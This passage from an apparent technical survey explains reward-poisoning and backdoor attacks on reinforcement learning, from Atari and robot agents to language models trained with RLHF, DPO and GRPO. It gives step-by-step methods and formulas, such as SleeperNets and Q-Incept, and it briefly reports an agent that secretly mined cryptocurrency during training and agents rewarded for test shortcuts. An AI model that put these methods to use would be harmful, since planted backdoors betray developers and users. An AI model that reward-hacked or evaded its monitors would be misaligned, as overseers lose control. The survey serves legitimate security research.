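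An altered environment leaves no false records, so to detect the attack the operator would have to compare the environment with how it should be. This may be easy when the changes are large. In one of the early grid worlds, the attacker raised the probability that certain moves left the agent in place by 79 percentage points, in effect building walls around the nearer goal. Changes in wind or friction could more easily pass for natural variation, particularly if nobody measures them.

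Hang Xu argues that third parties can often access environment settings. This is plausible for the surface of a test track but less convincing for simulators, where much robot training takes place, because someone who can edit the wind settings may also be able to edit the reward function. Outdoors, an attacker might influence conditions but could seldom set them precisely on schedule. The attacker would also have to practise somewhere, and Hang Xu notes that this is harder in larger environments because there are more possible changes to try and the target states are farther apart.

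## Poisoned datasets and backdoors

The environment attacks in the previous section require an attacker to adjust the wind or the terrain repeatedly while the agent learns. An attacker who supplies data for offline reinforcement learning can make all the changes before training starts. This attacker can read the whole dataset before changing any of it, but cannot adjust the attack based on how the learner responds.

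An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor needs to corrupt only the records that contain the trigger, but must also be able to display the trigger after deployment.

### Making bad policies look good

The online penalties described earlier work partly because the learner stops trying good actions and never learns how good they are. An offline learner already has whatever good actions the dataset contains. Most offline algorithms are also *pessimistic*, meaning they avoid actions the dataset doesn't cover because they cannot check what those actions lead to. If the data come from an expert, the learner tends to stay close to the expert's behaviour whatever the rewards are.

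Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed their *policy contrast attack* for such learners. They assume that the learner finds nearly the best policy among those the dataset covers, but nothing else about its algorithm. The attacker works in three steps:

1. Reverse the sign of every reward and train on the result. This produces a bad policy, $\pi_1$, that the dataset covers.
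2. Train on the genuine rewards to get a good policy. Lower the rewards for actions close to it and train again to find a different one, until there are five.
3. Raise the recorded rewards for actions close to the bad policy's, and replace the rewards for actions close to a good policy's with a low value.

If $d$ is the distance between two actions and $r$ is a chosen radius, the false rewards are

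$$\hat R(s,a) = \begin{cases} R(s,a) + \Delta_1\left(1 - \dfrac{d(a,\pi_1(s))}{r}\right) & \text{if } d(a,\pi_1(s)) \le r \\[2mm] -\Delta_2 & \text{if not, but a good policy's action is within } r \\[1mm] R(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The targeted online attacks needed a competent policy that someone had trained in the environment. Here the attacker trains both the good and the bad policies on the dataset, so it never has to act in the environment. But it needs the complete dataset and enough computing power to train several policies.

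The attacker had a large budget in the main experiments. It could change each reward by up to twice the largest reward in the dataset, and its total change could be as large as that from reversing the sign of 30 per cent of the rewards. Reversing a reward's sign changes it by twice its size, so the total limit was about 60 per cent of the combined size of all the rewards.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "medium-expert" data add an expert's records, and "medium-replay" data are the records a learner collected on its way to medium skill. The attacker always trained its policies with a different algorithm from the learner's. These are the average scores over five runs:

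| Dataset | Learner | No attack | Policy contrast | 30% reversed at random | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | −0.2 |
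| Hopper, medium-replay | CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 0.7 |

The attack reduced the total score from 488.4 to 331.4, or by 32 per cent, while random reversals on the same budget reduced it by 15 per cent. Most of the damage came from two of the medium-replay datasets, which contain plenty of bad behaviour for the learner to adopt. On the Walker2d medium data, even reversing every reward lowered the learner's score by only 17 per cent, because a pessimistic learner that stays close to a half-trained policy cannot do much worse than that policy.

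The policy contrast attack wasn't always the most damaging. An attack adapted from the online setting to promote a random policy reduced IQL's score on the HalfCheetah medium-replay data from 44.3 to 1.7. On the Hopper medium-replay data, random reversals also did slightly more damage than the policy contrast attack. In a separate test on the Hopper medium-expert data, the policy contrast attack harmed all four algorithms that Xu and colleagues tried (TD3+BC, CQL, AWAC and ReBRAC), though AWAC held up much better than the others.

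Other attackers exploit the learner's dependence on data coverage more directly. Zhou et al. (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found rare sequences of decisions in the dataset and poisoned them, so that the data no longer covered them adequately. Altering 1 per cent of the dataset reduced the agent's performance by as much as 90 per cent. Yu et al. (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, describe an attack with a delayed effect. The agent performs normally after offline training but deteriorates when its developer continues training it online, so a developer who tested it only before online training would not notice the attack.

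### A backdoor in a public dataset

BAFFLE, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and takes no part in training, uses a similar method to find bad actions. The attacker trains an agent on the dataset to minimise its return. Picking out records with low rewards isn't enough, because a reasonably competent policy usually collected the data, and an action with a low immediate reward may lead to higher rewards later. Gong and colleagues point out that training an agent to minimise its return would work badly online. A robot trained this way would fall over immediately and never discover how to fail in other situations, whereas a stored dataset already covers many situations.

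The attacker then replaces 10 per cent of the records. Each replacement keeps the original state but adds the trigger, substitutes the failing agent's action, and assigns a reward higher than 75 per cent of the genuine ones, which makes the action attractive but is well within the normal range. In a driving task, the trigger was a white patch covering less than 1 per cent of the camera image. In three robot tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), it was a combination of three velocity readings, each set to its median value so that none looked unusual by itself.

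Gong and colleagues used nine offline algorithms to train agents on each task's poisoned data. Without the trigger, the agents scored on average 3.4 per cent less than agents trained on clean data. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, their performance fell by 63.2 per cent on Hopper, 53.9 per cent on HalfCheetah, 64.7 per cent on Walker2d and 47.4 per cent on the driving task. Further training on clean data, for a tenth as long as the original training, barely weakened the backdoor.

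The driving average overstates the danger to agents that drive well. Most of the nine algorithms did not learn to drive well from this dataset, even without poisoning, and some of the largest percentage losses came from agents that were already scoring close to the minimum. The three that drove well (behaviour cloning, CQL and IQL) lost 27 per cent on average, and IQL lost only 9 per cent. Gong and colleagues conclude that no algorithm was immune, but their results show that an attacker who doesn't know the developer's choice of algorithm cannot predict how well the backdoor will work.

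### Planting a trigger step by step

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), an early paper on backdoors in online learning, compares two levels of access. The stronger attacker is a company hired to train an agent, and it can change states, actions and rewards. The weaker attacker can change only states and rewards. It supplies a tampered training environment to a customer, who runs the training and can watch it. Neither attacker changes the learning algorithm or the network's architecture.

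Both attackers occasionally add a small square of pixels to the corner of a video game screen. The stronger one then makes the agent take the target action half the time and some other action the other half, while the weaker one must let the agent choose its own action. Both then set the reward to 1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

The negative rewards are necessary because the learner, an actor-critic algorithm, evaluates each action by its *advantage*, the difference between the action's value and the average value of acting in that state. If every action earned 1 when the square was present, the learner would assign a high value to states with the square but would not learn to favor the target action. Kiourti and colleagues also tested an untargeted version in which the attacker chooses actions at random and rewards each with 1 when the square is present, which teaches the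 agent to act at random.

The targeted attacks worked after the attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 per cent. Across six Atari games, the agents chose the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the square appeared. In Breakout, where the player must keep hitting a ball with a paddle, a normal agent survived an average of 723 steps with the square on the screen. The agents under the stronger and weaker attacks survived 24 and 26 steps, roughly the time between hits. Without the square, they survived 660 and 621 steps, compared with 613 for the normal agent. Control over the agent's actions therefore made little difference in this game.

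This poisoning rate is much lower than BAFFLE's 10 per cent, but online training uses far more data, so the number of false records was of a similar order of magnitude. BAFFLE's attacker replaced between 10,000 and 200,000 records, depending on the size of the dataset.

### Why fixed trigger rewards can fail

Atari turned out to be an easy test. Rathbun and colleagues proved that rewards of a fixed size fail to plant a backdoor in some environments, however often the attacker uses them. Suppose that in some state the target action ends the episode with no reward, while the alternative leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the alternative is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the attacker adds the trigger and sets the immediate reward to 1 for the target action and −1 for the alternative, the target action is worth 1 and the alternative is worth $-1 + 9 = 8$, so the learner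 ignores the trigger.

Rewards of 5 and −5 would also be enough here. But large bonuses can distort the agent's ordinary behaviour, because the agent collects more of them in longer episodes. For example, a bonus of 40 on 0.5 per cent of steps adds an average of 0.2 per step. Rathbun and colleagues built an environment in which such a bonus makes the agent take a slow route instead of a fast one.

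SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting the false reward to what happens next. In a state with the trigger, the reward becomes

$$r'_t = \mathbb{1}[a_t = a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $a^\dagger$ is the target action and $V$ is the value of the learner's current policy. The subtraction cancels all future rewards, so the target action is worth exactly 1 and every other action is worth 0. In the example, the alternative's reward becomes $0 - 9 = -9$, which cancels the 9 it would earn later.

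A second adjustment protects the agent's normal behaviour. If $\tilde s_t$ is the state with the trigger and $s_t$ is the same state without it, the attacker changes the previous reward to

$$r'_{t-1} = r_{t-1} - \gamma V(\tilde s_t) + \gamma V(s_t)$$

In the example, the clean state is worth 9 to an agent that acts well, and the triggered state is worth 1 to an agent that has learned the backdoor. The attacker therefore adds $0.9 \times (9 - 1) = 7.2$ to the previous reward. Earlier states keep their true values, so the agent has no incentive to seek or avoid the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy under these false rewards always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is optimal in the original environment when the trigger is absent.

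### What waiting until the end provides

Both formulas depend on future rewards, which an attacker doesn't yet know when editing each step as it happens. An attacker who waits until the episode ends can add up the rewards that followed each step and use the total as an estimate of $V$. The estimate is noisy because it comes from a single episode, but it is right on average.

The guarantee comes from the reward formula, and the timing makes the formula easy to apply. A step-by-step attacker with an accurate model of the environment's values could produce nearly the same rewards. BadRL, an earlier attack, uses such a model to choose when to attack, but Rathbun and colleagues note that the attacker has to train it in the victim's environment, which may be private. Waiting until the end of the episode removes that requirement. The proof assumes exact values, triggers that never occur naturally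 and a learner that finds the optimal policy, so it doesn't guarantee success in any particular training run.

In experiments with PPO on six tasks, including simulated driving, Bitcoin trading and two Atari games, SleeperNets had a 100 per cent success rate on every task. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned agents achieved at least 96.5 per cent of an unpoisoned agent's return. The weaker version of TrojDRL did almost as well on the Atari games, with success rates of 98.4 and 99.8 per cent, but its success rate was 57.2 per cent on a task where a car merges onto a motorway. On a racing task, its agent achieved only 26.6 per cent of an unpoisoned agent's return when the trigger was absent.

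A further test on the motorway task helps separate the two adjustments. Rathbun and colleagues switched off the subtraction of future rewards and kept only the correction to the previous reward, so SleeperNets gave the same rewards in triggered states as the older attacks did. It still exceeded 95 per cent success when the attacker altered 0.25 per cent of steps, which neither rival attack managed. However, the false rewards of plus or minus 40 were large, given that an entire normal episode was worth about 15 in the group's later tests on this task.

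SleeperNets altered less than 0.05 per cent of steps, and only 0.0006 per cent in the trading task. It kept the rates this low by pausing the poisoning whenever the backdoor already worked every time. To know when to pause, the attacker has to find out how the current policy responds to the trigger. The recorded episodes don't show this, because the agent chose its actions before the attacker inserted the trigger. The attacker would presumably have to query the policy as well.

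The attacker must also be able to rewrite an episode before the learner uses it, either in the replay buffer or in the batch waiting for the next update. This requires access to the training machine, as Rathbun and colleagues assume, and not just to the link to the environment. The attack needs little prior knowledge, but an attacker with this much access might also be able to copy or replace the trained model.

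### Staying within the normal range of rewards

SleeperNets can require very large rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the alternative action in the example is worth 99, and the attacker has to cancel all of it. Many training programs clip rewards to a narrow range, which would remove most of the attack's effect. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 in the Atari game Q\*bert. Genuine rewards in that game lie between 0 and 1, so a simple range check would catch these values.

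If the attacker must keep rewards between 0 and 1, the target action in the example can earn at most 1, while the alternative is still worth 9. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often doesn't help, because the learner then estimates that action's low reward more accurately.

The *inception attack* changes the recorded action instead. The attacker finds a step at which the agent took a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded state and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the training data, the target action is then followed by the good action's results. In the example, the target action is recorded with a reward of 1 and later steps add 9, for a total of 10, so it looks better than the alternative.

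The Q-Incept attack trains its own deep Q-network on the agent's experience to find suitable steps, favouring actions that were much better or much worse than average. It relabels the good actions as the target action and gives them the highest reward seen so far. If a bad action wasn't the target, the attack keeps its label and gives it the lowest reward, which makes ignoring the trigger appear to lead to low reward.

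The tests used PPO on seven tasks and limited all three attacks to rewards within the range of genuine ones. The table shows how often the agent took the target action when the trigger appeared.

| Task | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
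| Pac-Man | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The relabelling accounts for most of the difference. Without it, Q-Incept's success rate on the network defence task stayed below 5 per cent. Rathbun and colleagues report that the attack had little effect on normal performance. When the trigger was absent, agents poisoned by Q-Incept generally scored about as well as those poisoned by the other two attacks. They did somewhat worse on Pac-Man, averaging 583 points against 666 for SleeperNets and 671 for TrojDRL, although scores varied widely between runs.

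Highway Merge was difficult to attack even when the attacker altered one step in ten. All its genuine rewards are positive, so an attacker who stays within their range cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. The target action, merging right, can also cause a crash that ends the episode.

Q-Incept replaces some of the agent's recorded actions with false ones, a change that Sun and colleagues had ruled out for online learners because they considered it too easy to check. A separate log of the agent's actions would expose every relabelled step if the attacker could not edit it, but an attacker who controls the whole training machine may be able to.

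### When the attacker does the training

*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the victim either pays the attacker to train an agent or downloads one the attacker has already trained. It targets *safe reinforcement learning*, in which the agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. In the experiments, agents had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas.

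The attacker first trains a safe policy and a reckless one that ignores the cost. It then trains the agent to imitate one and avoid the other, depending on whether the trigger is present. If $a^+$ is the action to imitate, $a^-$ is the one to avoid and $J$ measures the difference between the agent's choice and a given action, the main part of the training objective is to minimise

$$\lambda J(\pi, a^+) - (1-\lambda) J(\pi, a^-)$$

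The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. When the trigger is present, $a^+$ comes from the reckless policy and $a^-$ from the safe one, and the policies swap roles when it is absent. The rewards and costs can stay genuine because the attacker writes the backdoor into the objective.

The trigger was five vases arranged in a cross. In one set of tests, the attacker used it in about one training episode in five, far more often than the attacks above could. With the vases in random positions, the agents' average costs were 20.8 for simulated cars, 22.9 for points and 22.7 for ants, all under the safety limit of 25. With the trigger, they rose to 35.8, 55.2 and 41.7. Rewards rose too, so an operator who watched only the rewards would see an improvement. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents' reward was 23 per cent lower than an ordinary safe policy's for the car, 6 per cent lower for the point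 and 13 per cent higher for the ant.

This attacker trains the agent, so it chooses the algorithm and doesn't have to guess the update rule. It can also change rewards without limit, and nobody else sees the training data. It does need to know enough about the customer's task to train a convincing agent, and the customer has to trust the result.

A backdoor attack also needs a way to show the agent the trigger. The square in TrojDRL appears on the game screen, so someone has to alter the agent's input. BAFFLE's robot triggers require control over velocity readings, while the vases only have to be in the right places. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) showed that a trigger can also be made of ordinary parts of the scene. In a grid world with a river of lava and three extra lava squares, the agent normally reached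 the goal safely, but it walked into the lava when the extra squares lined up with the river to form a cross.

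## Reinforcement learning of language models and what outsiders can reach

The agents in the previous section play games or control robots. Developers train language models with some of the same algorithms but use far more outside material, so an attacker may not need to break into any system.

### How the training works

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and usually trains it further to imitate example responses to prompts. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). In the reinforcement learning that follows, the prompt is the state, the model's response is the action, and the reward is a score for the response.

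In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, it estimates the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ as

$$\sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of 2 points, for example, means an 88 per cent chance. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the stored comparisons, so it is closer to offline learning.

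In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to give answers like the correct ones. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

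Annotators supply the comparisons, and users supply ratings. Many prompts and tasks come from public datasets. Vendors sell complete training environments, including the code that calculates the reward. The starting checkpoint, which is the model before reinforcement learning, also carries whatever someone planted in its earlier training data.

### Supplying preference data

An annotator can poison RLHF by marking the worse of two responses as the better one. Early attacks of this kind used a fixed trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2024) planted a single word that made a model comply with harmful requests in general, and Wang and colleagues (2024) biased a model towards longer responses. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary users are unlikely to type a rare trigger word. They wanted a backdoor that people would set off without knowing about it, so they used an emotional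 tone as the trigger. The poisoned model is meant to comply with violent requests from angry users and refuse the rest.

The attacker alters a small share of the comparisons and doesn't know the training settings. Dutta and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO on a public set of comparisons. With 1 per cent of the comparisons poisoned (about 400), the models gave harmful responses to between 42 and 72 per cent of violent requests with angry wording that they hadn't seen in training. With 10 per cent poisoned, the range was 76 to 86 per cent.

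The backdoor accounts for only some of these responses. Dutta and colleagues gave the same requests to models whose trigger was a rare word, which the requests didn't contain. At 1 per cent poisoning, these models still gave harmful responses 20 to 49 per cent of the time, so the tone-based attack added 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. The other harmful responses may have occurred because small models refuse unreliably, or because the poisoning also affected requests without the trigger.

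In most tests, the attacker used the victim's own base model to choose representative angry phrases, which an outsider couldn't do with a closed model. Using a different model made little difference, lowering success on Llama-3.2-1B from 56 to 51 per cent at 1 per cent poisoning. Switching from DPO to PPO also lowered success by only three or four percentage points on the two models tested.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found PPO much harder to poison. Reversing 5 per cent of the comparisons used to train the reward model had almost no effect by itself. DPO was far more vulnerable, and poisoning 1.5 per cent of its comparisons gave a success rate of 93 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B. The two papers may disagree about PPO because Dutta and colleagues also used their poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning. Sanderson and colleagues found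 that poisoning both stages can succeed with PPO even when poisoning either stage alone fails.

### Only a rating button

A user has less control than an annotator, because the model writes the responses and the user can only choose the prompt and rate the result. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether this is enough to teach a model something false. Because a model's responses vary between attempts, the attacker can use a prompt that sometimes produces the falsehood and give a thumbs-up to the responses that state it. The attack requires no knowledge of the model's parameters or algorithm, but it works only if the provider trains on the ratings.

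The main experiments trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with KTO, an algorithm that learns directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it chose the false one 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 65 per cent after. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so in the animal test the attack removed the model's preference for the truth but gave it only a modest preference for the falsehood.

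Open questions were much harder to poison. On both topics, the model went back to its original answers even when the attacker supplied 40 per cent of 5,000 ratings. In a preliminary test with half of 10,000 ratings poisoned, it repeated the falsehood 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce. After only 200 poisoned ratings, 60 per cent of the model's open-ended solutions contained the flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily make a model favour something it can already do than teach it a new fact.

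They also conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 genuine ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. If so, having more honest users wouldn't protect large providers. But this result comes from the easier two-option test, and a popular service could have far more than 100 genuine ratings for every poisoned one.

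The attack was also much weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report 11 per cent on the two-option test and 5 per cent on open questions, and call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to reconcile with the 65 per cent above. They did not test a reward model with PPO, so their evidence about full RLHF is indirect.

### Adding tasks to a verifiable dataset

Sanderson and colleagues consider GRPO essentially immune to preference poisoning because RLVR uses no human preferences. An attacker can still supply tasks, however. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who adds items to a training dataset without changing the checker. Each item combines a harmful request with a genuine problem that has a correct answer, and the attacker designs it so that a model that refuses the request also misses the reward. GRPO then favours the responses that comply. The attacker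 adds states in which the genuine reward already favours the target policy, and never falsifies a reward.

The attacker must know what kind of answers the checker accepts, but not which model the developer is training. Guo and colleagues chose the poisoned items using surrogate models from the Llama 3 family. Selecting the items on which the surrogates' results varied most raised the success rate by 16 to 19 percentage points on three benchmarks. They added 200 items to datasets of 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding tasks, so 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of the data was poisoned.

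The success rate with the trigger rose from 14 to 69 per cent, averaged over five models and the three kinds of task. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the attack transferred beyond the surrogates' family. The attack also reached a success rate of 84 per cent on maths and 80 per cent on code with a small reasoning model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe and accurate as models trained on clean tasks. The size of the clean dataset made little difference as long as the number of poisoned items stayed the same, which fits what Hillel and colleagues found.

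However, Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of eight responses to a request was harmful, so the success rate for a single response would be lower. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.35, a large increase but less striking than the same model's 67 per cent success rate on maths.

All the RLVR experiments used GRPO. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is a long set of instructions and therefore easier to detect than a single word. The poisoned items also contain openly harmful requests, so anyone who searched a maths dataset for non-maths text would probably find them.

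### Poisoning before reinforcement learning begins

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has no access to the reinforcement learning data, the reward or the training program. The attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the model very occasionally sends a question to an outside server, which the attacker runs and which returns correct answers. When the developer later trains the model on clean tasks with an uncompromised checker, responses that used the server earn more reward, and GRPO makes them more common.

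Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in at most 0.2 per cent of responses. Afterwards, they did so for nearly all training questions and for about 20 and 13 per cent, respectively, of questions from other datasets. When the Haiku experiment was repeated with three random seeds, the rate on training questions was only 40 to 65 per cent.

A version with a trigger needed only 30 poisoned examples for Qwen and 9 for Haiku. On questions from other datasets that contained the trigger, the contact rate rose from about 1 per cent to 30 per cent for Qwen and from near zero to 73 per cent for Haiku. Without the trigger, the rate was zero for Qwen and about 7 per cent for Haiku.

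The server can also teach the model things unrelated to the task, because the model copies extra text from the server's reply into a response that earns a reward. In one test, Qwen's rate of recommending one brand of 3D printer rose from 7 to 68 per cent on questions it hadn't seen in training. In another, the rate of insecure code rose from 6 to 72 per cent, counting only responses in which the model didn't contact the server. It stayed at 2 per cent for a model without the backdoor. On Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points. The brand attack failed on Haiku, which recognised the text as advertising and refused to copy it, although Haiku could still be made to send questions to the server.

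Amplification also failed when the planted behaviour was too weak. Lai and colleagues repeated the full 600 steps of training on a version of Qwen with less poison, and the backdoor stayed dormant. GRPO can only reinforce a behaviour that appears in the sampled responses. Qwen produced 64 responses per step, so a contact rate of 0.2 per cent gives about one contact every eight steps, while 0.01 per cent gives about four in the whole run.

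The paper leaves unclear how much poison is enough. It puts the poisoned examples at less than 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data, but says the version that failed had a poison rate of 2 per cent. It also reports that no training response contacted the server during the first 144 steps, yet shows such responses gaining an advantage from around step 80, which can't both be true of the same run. The general explanation still looks sound, because in another run accuracy rose from 44 to 97 per cent as the contact rate rose from 2 to 97 per cent.

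Sanderson and colleagues found that clean training had the opposite effect. They poisoned 2 per cent of the refusals in their fine-tuning data, or 90 examples, and the models then gave harmful responses to over 90 per cent of requests containing the trigger. Clean DPO or PPO reduced that rate to almost zero. The reward probably explains the difference. Preference training penalised the harmful responses, whereas Lai and colleagues' checker rewarded correct answers, which the backdoor supplied.

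The suppressed backdoor returned, however, when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned 5 per cent of the comparisons used for the reward model and PPO. This happened in models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, but not in one with 1.7 billion. A round of clean DPO before PPO largely prevented the backdoor's return. Both poisoned stages also needed the same trigger, as attackers who used different triggers did not revive each other's backdoors. The combined attack therefore requires one attacker, or several who cooperate, with access to both stages.

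### How realistic each route is

All these attackers can work without the model's current parameters, but each one assumes something about the training.

| Work | Algorithm | Model | Reward | Algorithms tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Must learn from comparisons | Base model helpful but not necessary | Attacker supplies some of the comparisons | DPO, PPO |
| Hillel and colleagues | Must learn from user ratings | Attacker can only chat with it | Attacker rates its own conversations | KTO, DPO |
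| Guo and colleagues | Must reward checked answers | Surrogates from another family suffice | Attacker knows what the checker accepts | GRPO |
| Lai and colleagues | Must reward correct answers | Attacker knows how it calls tools | Attacker can supply correct answers | GRPO |

The rating button is the easiest route for outsiders to reach, and attacks through it have the weakest results. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement about GPT-4o flattering users excessively as evidence that providers do train on user feedback, but a provider could filter the ratings first. The preference attack needs more access than "annotator-level" suggests, because the attacker changes prompts as well as labels, which someone who only compares responses to fixed prompts can't do. Publishing a dataset is easy, but the attack works only if the developer chooses that dataset and trains on it without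 removing the strange items.

Lai and colleagues' attacker needs access to the earlier training data and a server that the model can reach throughout reinforcement learning. The researchers say this combination is hard to obtain in practice. Their server also had the correct answer to every training and test question, which would be difficult to arrange with a private set of tasks. A stronger model could supply the answers instead, but the attacker may not have one if the victim is already among the best models available.

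Outsiders can also reach training through the environments that laboratories buy, and the market for these is growing. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) describes Mechanize, a start-up reportedly working with Anthropic, and Prime Intellect, which runs an open hub where smaller developers can get ready-made environments. The data-labelling company Surge had set up a division to build environments. Inside Telecom's *RL Environments Ambition the Rise of Agentic AI Companies in the Race* quotes an investor as saying that the big laboratories build environments themselves but are also looking at outside vendors. It also repeats a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

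A vendor knows the tasks and the reward code because it wrote them, but may know very little about the learner. According to the research group Epoch AI, vendors don't always know how laboratories use their products. One founder couldn't tell how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing example solutions. Such a vendor is much like Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker, who needed the learner only to be competent. TrojDRL's weaker attacker also supplied a tampered environment, though only for Atari games.

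None of the language-model experiments above tests a malicious vendor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies a related attack, in which a compromised web page or tool misleads an agent while it produces training examples for another model. The attacker interfered with 200 of the 4,000 examples (5 per cent). However, the second model learns by imitating the examples, so this isn't an attack on reinforcement learning.

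A developer could inspect a vendor's reward code, but even code written in good faith can have serious flaws. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) notes that public environments usually calculate the reward from how an episode ends, for example by running tests on the finished code. An agent can sometimes pass by taking a shortcut, and rewarding the shortcut teaches it to do so again. A vendor who left such a loophole on purpose could plausibly call it a mistake.

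None of these papers documents a real attack on the reinforcement learning of a deployed language model. Lai and colleagues mention two accidents from 2026 papers and company reports. Neither involved an attacker, and in both the warning came from outside the training process. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The training monitors missed this, but cloud firewall alerts revealed it. OpenAI traced odd behaviour in a released model (the "goblin" episode) to a reward signal that went unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention.

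## When poisoning fails and what defences add

Many of the theorems in earlier sections assume the attacker can report arbitrarily low rewards, which many real systems would not accept. Rangi and colleagues showed that if false rewards must stay in the same range as genuine ones, some target policies cannot be imposed with any reasonable amount of tampering, even by an attacker who knows the whole environment.

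### A target that bounded rewards cannot reach

Their example has two states. Suppose that episodes last two steps and can start in either state. The average rewards are:

| | Stay | Move to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to stay wherever it is. False rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The attacker does not change the rewards for target actions, so that its total tampering does not grow in proportion to time.

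An agent that starts in state 1 and obeys earns 0.25 twice, or 0.5 in total. If it instead moves to state 2 and stays there, it earns whatever reward the attacker reports for the move, then a genuine 0.6. The attacker can't report a reward below 0, so disobeying earns at least 0.1 more than obeying.

The attacker could succeed by breaking either rule. It could report a reward below −0.1 for the move, or it could report 0 for the move and raise the reward for staying in state 1 to just over 0.3. In the second case, it would have to add this bonus in every episode that starts in state 1, for as long as training lasts.

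Swapping actions doesn't work here either. When the agent tries to move from state 1, the attacker can let it move, after which it can earn 1.6, or make it stay, after which it earns 0.5, the same as an obedient agent, so disobeying never looks worse than obeying. This is one of the targets that Liu and Lai had to exclude.

An attacker who controls both actions and rewards can succeed. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move from state 1 stays there, receives 0 and then earns at most 0.25, which is less than 0.5. The attacker doesn't need to know or estimate anything about the environment. The learner loses at least 0.25, the smallest average reward for a target action, each time it departs from the policy. So if regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes,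 the total amount of tampering grows at about the same rate.

This attack works only if the target actions earn some reward. In the two-state example from earlier sections, the target policy earns nothing, so reporting a reward of 0 for other actions would not make them look any worse.

### Testing whether a target is within reach

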